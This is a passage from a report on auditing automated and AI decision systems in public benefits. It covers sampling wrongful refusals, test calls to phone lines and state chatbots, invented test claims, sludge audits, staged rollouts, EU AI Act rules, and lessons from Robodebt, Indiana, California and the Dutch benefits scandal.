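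Removing an obstacle for some applicants can show whether it was causing eligible people to be refused. In the Los Angeles trial, flexible interviews raised approvals by six percentage points, according to *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues, 2023). If about 42% of applicants would otherwise have been refused on procedural grounds, at least one in seven of those refusals went to someone the county could have approved. The true share is probably higher, because the trial left the other paperwork in place.

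Records of people who never return are harder to interpret, and an agency may say that these people no longer needed help. *The Financial Consequences of Being Denied Benefit Access* (Homonoff, Lee and Meckel, 2025) linked food stamp records to credit reports and found that procedural refusals led to more debt, more missed payments and lower credit scores. Many of those refused evidently still needed the money.

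### Claims that disappear before a decision

Some people give up before they are refused, so a sample of refusals will miss them. An agency can use its website's logs to find the screen where they stop. For example, of 1,000 people who start a form, 100 might leave after a calculator shows that they earn too much, and another 300 at the page that asks for pay slips. The agency could phone a random sample of the 300, help them finish, and count how many qualify. It could do the same for withdrawn claims and for conversations in which a confused person gives up on a chatbot.

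Other eligible people are still waiting, and the usual average processing time leaves them out because it counts only completed claims. Suppose the software sends 1,000 of January's claims to manual review. By the end of March, staff have decided 600 of them in an average of 40 days, and the other 400 have been open for two to three months. The reported average would be 40 days. A better measure follows everyone who applied in the same month and records what share had a decision after 30, 60 and 90 days. It needs separate figures for each triage path and for claims that turned out to be valid, because quick payments in the easy path would otherwise hide long waits in the slow one.

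Take-up rates account for eligible people who never applied, but they require a good estimate of who is eligible. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026) reports that participation in food stamps has fallen by more than 4.5 million people since the 2025 tax and spending law. FRAC attributes the losses to states denying eligible people or pushing them away. That probably explains part of the decline, but the law also changed who qualifies, and a count of participants can't separate the two causes.

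The government's Program Access Index is too rough to show whether eligible people are being refused. It divides a state's food stamp participants by its residents with incomes below 125% of the poverty line (leppekja, *Visualizing SNAP Performance Indicators*, 2025). The index stood at 0.8 in 2023. Some residents below that income line don't qualify for other reasons, and some above it do. A state could get a better measure by matching its food stamp list to Medicaid and payroll records, applying the current rules to each household, and counting how many eligible households receive the benefit.

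Surveys can find people whom all of these records miss. The Urban Institute's *Paperwork Burdens Cost One in Eight Working-Age SNAP Recipients Their Benefits* (2025) used national survey data to estimate benefit losses in 2024, including those due to missed notices. People may misremember why their payments stopped, so investigators can use a survey to decide where to look, but they need the case files to establish what happened.

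### Comparing groups

Agencies should calculate every measure by age, disability, language, region and any other characteristic the law protects, as well as by triage path. A higher refusal rate in one group may reflect different circumstances, but a higher rate of wrongful refusals is much harder to justify because the reviewers have already taken each person's circumstances into account.

A single sample of 400 refusals is too small to estimate the error rate for each group. A group that receives a tenth of the refusals will supply about 40 cases, with a margin of error of up to 15 points either way. Each group that matters needs its own sample of 400, and weighting the results by each group's share of refusals gives the overall rate. If software issues 10,000 refusals, half of them wrong, and staff issue 90,000, a tenth of them wrong, then 14,000 of the 100,000 refusals are wrong, or 14%.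 Pooling the two samples without weighting would give 30%.

### A model that learns from old refusals

If nobody re-examines a refused claim, the records contain no evidence that the refusal was wrong. Past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, which can make a bad model look accurate. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose staff decided 10,000 claims. They approved 6,000 correctly and refused 4,000, of which 1,600 were valid. An agency trains a model on these decisions and tests it on others made in the same way. A model that copied the staff perfectly would score 100% on the test, but it would be wrong about 16% of all claims and 40% of the claims it refused. Neither more data of the same kind nor a more powerful model would help.

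Models that predict payment errors have a related weakness. The payment error rate leaves out refused families, so these models can't learn which of them should have been paid. If a model's flags lead caseworkers to ask for more documents and eligible families give up, the model will appear to have worked. *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026), which describes what states can learn from modelling public food stamp data, reports that accuracy improves significantly if the model takes into account how close a household's benefit is to the maximum. The researchers also warn that imprecise targeting could add to hunger.

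The random sample of re-decided refusals supplies the missing outcomes. The agency should test the model against those outcomes and keep them out of its training data so that the test remains fair. The sample has to come from all refusals, including the ones the model was sure about. In Michigan, the computer's 40,000 fraud findings appeared correct until the agency reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed.

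### What agencies will object to

Reviewing 400 cases would be a small expense for a large agency, although cost is the usual objection. If a full review takes three hours, 400 take 1,200 hours, or about two-thirds of one official's working year. The Code of Federal Regulations' *7 CFR Part 275 Subpart C* (2023) already requires states to draw separate samples of paid and refused food stamp cases, and federal money covers part of the cost. West Virginia, a small state, completed 56 reviews of refused or ended cases in June 2026, according to the West Virginia OIG's *June 2026 Report* (2026), and at that rate would pass 400 in eight months.

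The objection is more serious for a small agency with a long queue, because the sample has to be just as large and the hours spent reviewing it could go to people who are waiting. The agency could start with 100 refusals. If half of all refusals were wrong, between 40% and 60% of the sample would probably be wrong, which is enough to know that the process needs to stop.

Privacy is the other common objection, since a full review means opening files on people's incomes, health and families. The auditor can work inside the agency's own systems and take out only totals. Colorado's unemployment trial did this with more than three million past eligibility questions, and only authorised people had access.

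Linking records and comparing groups requires more caution. The Dutch tax authority's use of nationality shows the risk of giving sensitive data to officials who decide claims. Agencies should store group data where auditors can use it but caseworkers and the software cannot. They should also tell claimants what the review is for and make taking part voluntary. In West Virginia's reviews of current recipients, people can lose their benefits if they refuse to cooperate. An auditor who phones someone the agency has turned away should promise that the call can't be used against them and that they will get the money they missed if the refusal was wrong.

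## What can test claims and staged rollouts reveal?

A random sample of refused claims leaves out people who never filed one, such as a woman who hung up after an hour on hold or a man who concluded from the agency's website that he didn't qualify. To find out what stopped them, an auditor has to call the number, ask the chatbot and fill in the form as a claimant would.

### Calling the office

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), began answering taxpayers' questions by phone in 1974. Four years later a House committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) how many calls got through, how long callers waited and how often the answers were right. Ho and colleagues report that in GAO's first small audit, the IRS answered 96% of calls, usually within about a minute, and 87% of its answers were correct. For harder questions that staff passed to a specialist, 79% of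 answers were correct.

GAO kept making test calls to the IRS over the next decade, with better questions and sampling. In 1987 it found that 38% of answers were wrong or incomplete, though part of the decline in accuracy may reflect the tougher test. The IRS objected to GAO's methods, and GAO admitted that nobody knew what a representative set of questions would look like. In 1988 the IRS set up its own system of test calls, with questions closer to those taxpayers asked. GAO checked the system a year later and found it reliable.

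The IRS reported that 91.4% of its answers on tax law were accurate for 2023, based on a random sample of recorded calls rather than test calls. Recordings show what people really ask, but they leave out everyone who never reached a person. The IRS received 47 million calls that year and answered 27.3 million, or 58%. If employees answered about 90% of those calls correctly, only about half of all calls ended with a correct answer from an employee, although many callers must have tried again.

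The Department of Labor doesn't require states to test their unemployment phone lines. In 2021 the economists Oeindrila Dube, Sendhil Mullainathan and Devin Pope made 2,000 calls to state benefit offices for *A Note on the Level of Customer Support by State Governments*. They checked only whether a caller with a question about an application could reach a person. Fewer than 40% of the calls to unemployment agencies reached one. Across all the services called, the rate was below 20% in New Jersey and Georgia and above 80% in New Hampshire and Wisconsin. If they spread the calls evenly, each state got about 40, which is enough to tell 20% from 80% but not to rank states with similar results.

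Official auditors can use the same method. National Audit Office (2005) staff called 18 British departments and agencies with a script about making a complaint. They looked up half the numbers in the Yellow Pages and got the other half from directory enquiries, so the test included finding the right number. They also asked for leaflets and timed how long these took to arrive. The office warned that a caller who got another operator on another day might have had a much better or worse experience. GSA (2020), the US agency that advises other federal agencies on their call centres, recommends such "secret shoppers" for checking whether staff give consistent and competent answers.

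### Three questions for 26 chatbots

Chatbots are easier to test than phone lines because anyone can type a question without posing as an applicant. Ho and colleagues found chatbots on the websites of 26 states and asked each the same three questions about unemployment insurance. They counted an answer as helpful if it addressed the question or linked to a page that did.

| Question | Helpful answers, out of 26 |
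|---|---|
| How to file a claim | 14 |
| Which documents to have ready | 8 |
| Whether someone who quit over health problems can qualify | 6 |

New York's chatbot, which had won an award, failed all three questions. Georgia had advertised that its chatbot identified requests correctly 99% of the time, but the chatbot could not answer the question about documents.

Some replies could have put people off claiming. When asked the question about documents, New Jersey's chatbot replied that pandemic benefits had ended, which might lead a claimant to think there was nothing left to claim. When asked the health question, Colorado's chatbot warned that quitting without good cause just to get benefits is fraud and can lead to criminal penalties.

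Five states used generative AI, and their chatbots did much better on the three questions. The researchers then gave these five a harder test of 11 questions. Indiana's chatbot got 10 right, Florida's and Mississippi's got 9 each, Michigan's got 6 and South Dakota's got 3. None accepted a false claim that anyone unhappy at work can quit and collect benefits. They did worse with calculations and dates. In Florida, a worker must have earned at least 1.5 times the wages of her best quarter. For someone whose best quarter was $3,000, that comes to $4,500, but the chatbot concluded that $7,000 was not enough.

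An auditor looking for barriers should record the direction of each error as well as the score. Florida's mistake would turn away someone who met the earnings test. Indiana's only mistake was to require three job-search activities a week instead of two, which gives people extra work. Mississippi's chatbot put the earnings requirement too low and the maximum benefit $40 too high. Those errors might lead someone to file a claim that would be denied, which does less harm than giving up on a valid one.

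A claimant who follows bad advice from a government employee has little recourse, because American courts rarely hold the government to it. Ho and colleagues expect courts to treat chatbot advice the same way.

The first version of the audit ran in August 2024 and the second in July 2025. In the first, Indiana's chatbot contradicted the state's own handbook on several questions. Nevada's chatbot had disappeared by the second. A 2026 model would probably not make Florida's arithmetic mistake, but a better model doesn't help if the state gives it an outdated web page. States therefore need to repeat the test whenever the model or the rules change.

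The audit did not test human staff for comparison, and they might have done worse, since states often put their newest employees on the phones. User satisfaction is no substitute for checking the answers. In a British experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, chatbots slightly slowed people's search for information but made the task feel easier and increased their trust in AI.

### Claims with known answers

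An auditor can use invented claims to test software that decides claims. Two experienced officials write the claims and agree on the right decision for each before anyone runs the software. The auditor then puts the claims through a copy of the system that can't send letters or payments, and counts how many valid claims it refuses and how many invalid ones it approves.

Pairs of claims make the test more precise. Suppose the auditor writes 200 valid claims and makes a second version of each that differs only in a misspelled employer name. If the software refuses 18 claims only when the name is misspelled and 2 only when it is correct, the spelling is almost certainly the cause. If spelling made no difference, 18 or more of those 20 refusals would fall on the misspelled version only about once in 5,000 tests. The same method can test the effect of a middle initial, a foreign nationality or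 a job that began halfway through the year. Language models can give different answers to the same claim, so the auditor should run each version several times.

Invented claims tend to be tidier than real ones. An auditor can also test the AI on old claims, as Magesh and colleagues did in Colorado's unemployment trial. The AI's answers should be checked against reviewers' new decisions on those claims, not the original decisions. Many agencies would find this harder than Colorado did, because they lack a secure computing system that can run the AI or managers willing to give up staff time.

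The law limits both methods. Lying to a benefits agency is an offence in most countries, so researchers can't file made-up claims in a live system on their own initiative. A made-up unemployment claim would also trigger a letter to a real employer. Replaying real claims means using people's records for a purpose they may not have expected, so the agency needs a legal basis.

Government auditors with legal authority can go further and submit fictitious claims. In 2014 GAO made 12 fictitious applications for subsidised health insurance through the federal marketplace, and 11 of them got coverage. GAO was looking for weaknesses that a fraudster could exploit, so its applicants were not entitled to coverage. Auditors could also submit fictitious applicants who do meet the rules, each with a missing pay slip or an unusual job history, and count how many the agency turns away.

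Even a perfect score on test claims doesn't measure the effort of claiming, because invented claimants don't miss a shift for an interview or give up in frustration.

### Counting steps, documents and hours

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the word "sludge" for excessive or unjustified friction, and has proposed that organisations audit themselves for it. The government of New South Wales in Australia developed a method for these audits, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published results from government teams elsewhere that used it. The auditor maps every step a person goes through, estimates the time and cost of each, and considers how the steps feel and whom they exclude.

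The auditor should run test claims before the agency adopts a new AI tool and again afterwards. Suppose software that reads documents saves officials 10 minutes a claim, but claimants spend 25 more minutes photographing papers and uploading them again when the software rejects a blurred picture. Each claim then takes 15 minutes longer in total.

| For 100,000 claims | Hours |
|---|---|
| Saved by officials | 16,700 |
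| Added for claimants | 41,700 |
| Net increase in work | 25,000 |

The agency's accounts would show only the first line. The auditor should time real claimants, because officials already know what each question means. The average also hides people who struggle, so the auditor should report the slowest tenth separately. Some of the claimants timed should have no AI agent, or a form that software can fill in will appear easier than it is for people without one.

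Hours are an incomplete measure of burden, since some of the people who gave up when American disability offices closed probably did so more because the process was difficult than because it took too long. A sludge audit also can't show whether a burden is justified. For example, a 20-minute identity check may prevent a lot of theft.

These audits are most useful before demand surges. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments check in advance how exposed each service is to AI-driven demand. They see the highest near-term risk where claims are worth a lot of money but have always been hard to file, as with court claims and tax returns. If an agency knows which steps in such a service serve no purpose, it can remove them early instead of hurriedly adding a fee.

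### Rolling out a tool in stages

Before-and-after counts can't separate a tool's effect from other changes at the same time. For example, several states reported fewer calls after launching chatbots, but many had launched them at the peak of the pandemic, when calls were going to fall anyway. A staged rollout gives the tool to some claims or places first, so evaluators can compare them with the rest.

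Suppose a state receives 4,000 claims a month and uses software on a random half. Both halves should contain about the same share of valid claims. If the state approves 60% of the claims handled by staff alone and 55% of those handled with the software, the margin of error on the difference is about three percentage points, so the gap is probably real. With only 500 claims in each half, the margin would be about six points, and the state couldn't tell whether the gap was real. To explain a real gap, the state has to reassess a sample of refusals from each half, because the software may be refusing valid claims or catching invalid ones that staff miss.

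Randomly assigning half of claims to the software can give misleading results when the same officials handle both halves. If the software settles its easy claims quickly, staff have more time for the other half. Waits then get shorter for both, and the software seems less useful than it is. If the software's mistakes lead to angry phone calls, answering them slows down both halves. Comparing whole offices avoids this problem as long as each has its own staff and queue. The state should then choose at random the order in which offices get the software, which Indiana failed to do.

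A rollout may succeed even when its results look like failure. Ho and colleagues give the example of a call centre that hears from 10,000 people a month, while another 5,000 have questions but never call. If a new chatbot serves only those 5,000, the number of calls stays the same even though 5,000 more people get help. An agency that counted completed applications from eligible people would notice the improvement.

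By the time a tool goes live, the agency has usually paid for it and announced the savings, so managers will be tempted to explain away a bad month. They should therefore write down beforehand which results would stop it and who gives the order. For the software in this example, the state could agree to suspend automatic refusals if either of these happens:

- A sample shows that the software's rate of wrongful refusals is more than five points above the staff's.
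- The share of claims still undecided after 60 days rises by a fifth compared with the other half.

Checking more often makes a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of one, ten independent checks have about a 40% chance of at least one. That risk would be too high when deciding whether to buy the software permanently. It is easier to accept when deciding whether to pause refusals, because a false alarm means a few weeks of slower work, whereas missing a real problem leaves entitled people without their money.

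The trial also has to test the process the agency will use. HMRC's travel-data pilot was a poor guide to the national rollout, which had less experienced staff and no early payroll check.

One objection to assigning the tool by lottery is that treating two identical claimants differently is unfair. But as long as nobody knows whether the tool helps, a lottery deprives no one of a proven advantage, and everyone keeps the same right to a correct decision and an appeal. It would become unfair if the agency continued the experiment after the answer was clear. Ho and colleagues also object that demanding tests only of AI protects bad manual systems like Missouri's phone line. They would let agencies run small pilots with little paperwork, and agencies that have never measured their staff's accuracy could do so during the pilot.

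### Who has the power to test

National audit offices can usually inspect an agency's files and systems even if its managers object. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit used this power to examine nine algorithms that the government was using, and found that six did not meet basic requirements on matters such as data quality, privacy and security. In 2024 it counted more than 400 AI systems across the government and reported that public bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. These reviews check whether agencies manage their software properly, but they don't decide claims again, so a well-documented algorithm could pass while refusing eligible people.

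The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, gives regulators further powers. It treats AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them (wording from artificialintelligenceact.eu). The duties for such systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

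The European Commission's *Article 27* requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment covers who will be affected, how they might be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. The public body must send the result to the national regulator. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it must also tell people that it uses such AI in decisions about them. Equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can get the documents through the regulator. However, Article 27 does not require public bodies to measure how often claims are wrongly refused.

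The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists software that flags applications for a fraud check as an example of high-risk AI, even though an official takes over afterwards, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. Software that only decides which official gets a file is not high-risk. The Commission also exempts tools that summarise medical reports if the official reviews the relevant information before deciding, but this condition may offer little protection when the official has 60 files a day. These classifications may change, since the Commission was consulting on draft guidelines when McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* described them.

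A larger gap is that the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging. It would have covered the Dutch risk model, which learned from past applications.

The 2026 regulation also makes it easier for public bodies that use AI to audit for bias, though it does not require them to do so. They may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, for these audits if no other data would do, and they must protect the data and delete it afterwards.

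In the United States, much depends on contracts and courts. Federal purchasing rules let an agency require and test a working prototype before committing to the full system, but they don't bind the states. California requires an evaluation after large computing contracts, but the form only has yes-or-no boxes for whether the work was on time, within budget and otherwise as agreed. In the Missouri food stamp case, the judge ordered the state to report its average call wait times and the share of denials caused by missed interviews. Before signing, an agency that wants to test a supplier's software should make sure the contract gives it the right to run test claims.

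### Preparing for the test

An agency that knows the test questions can prepare for them. It could write perfect replies to the three questions that Ho and colleagues published and leave the rest of its chatbot unchanged. It could put its best staff on the phones during an audit, or cut its recorded waiting time by dropping calls before they join the queue. Software can also be built to detect a test. Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests and made diesel cars run cleaner only while they lasted.

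Auditors can make this harder by keeping most of their questions secret and replacing them after each round. They should choose the dates themselves and call from ordinary phones at different hours. Test claims should resemble real ones closely enough that neither staff nor software can pick them out, which includes having typing errors and missing papers about as often as real claims do.

A second measure from a different source is the best protection against misleading test results. If software decides 95% of test claims correctly but only 70% of a random sample of real ones, either the test is too easy or someone has prepared for it. An outsider should also check the tests that an agency runs on itself, as GAO did with the IRS's test calls in 1989. Large penalties make cheating more attractive, as shown by the American states that biased their food stamp error reports. An auditor might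 therefore respond to a poor first result by requiring repairs and a new test, and penalize only agencies that hide errors.

### Five systems under the same tests

Applied to the systems described earlier, these tests would have given different warnings, and one of them would have missed the main problem.

Robodebt's error was the easiest to catch. A test claim for an invented person who earned A$13,000 in half a year and nothing while on benefits would have produced a debt of A$2,860, when the correct debt was zero. The department could also have rerun 400 files in which its officers had already obtained pay records from employers, and compared the debts calculated from averaged income with those calculated from the records. Those files came from people likely to have large overpayments, so averaging would have seemed more accurate on them than it was for the public, but it would still have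 failed for people with irregular work.

In California, staff could have phoned 400 of the flagged claimants before the freeze. Going by later figures, about 220 of them would have been legitimate. Even if only 150 had answered and proved who they were, the department would have known that more than a third of the people on its list were wrongly flagged.

Indiana automated its first 12 counties five months before the next 27. Two months after the first rollout, 11,000 documents were waiting, and test calls would have gone unanswered. It isn't known whether enrollment had clearly fallen by then, because Wu and Meyer's main estimates are for enrollment after a year.

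The Dutch case shows a limit of deciding old cases again. Reviewers who applied the law as the highest court read it before October 2019 would have marked most of the full repayment demands as correct. To find the problem, an auditor would have had to compare each debt with the mistake behind it and ask whether €11,520 was a reasonable response to an €80 mistake.

| System | Cases decided again | Test calls or claims | Sludge audit | Staged rollout |
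|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Error rate among lifted holds, perhaps near the projected 23% | Over 80% of calls reached a person in 2021, across state services | No new steps for claimants | Whether holds left to staff took longer |
| California | About 55% of flagged claims legitimate | Fewer than 1% of callers reached an employee | An identity check with no warning | The same 55% in a small first batch |
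| Indiana | Refusals over papers the agency had lost | Calls unanswered | Families resending papers the county already had | Enrollment falling behind other counties |
| Robodebt | Debts without proof of fortnightly income | False debts for people who worked part of the year | Payslips up to five years old, and no phone number | About 60% of people not replying |
| Dutch benefits | Little before October 2019 | A higher risk score for a foreign parent with an identical application | Parents not told which document was missing | Whether the model picked out more errors than chance, and whose |

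Most of the warnings would have come before the harm reached its full size. The dates below assume that someone ran the tests at the first opportunity.

| System | Earliest warning | What happened | Data still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | January 2021 | State auditors criticised the lack of checks about a year later | How long valid claims waited when the model left them to staff |
| California | December 2020, before the freeze | The Legislative Analyst published the count of legitimate claims in 2022 | How many of the 500,000 unconfirmed claims were valid |
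| Indiana | December 2007 to March 2008 | The state halted the rollout in January 2009 | How many of the missing recipients qualified |
| Robodebt | Before the 2015 launch | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 | How many of the 433,000 people owed nothing |
| Dutch benefits | 2013, if the model already used nationality then | The data protection authority reported in July 2020 | How many recognised victims the model had flagged |
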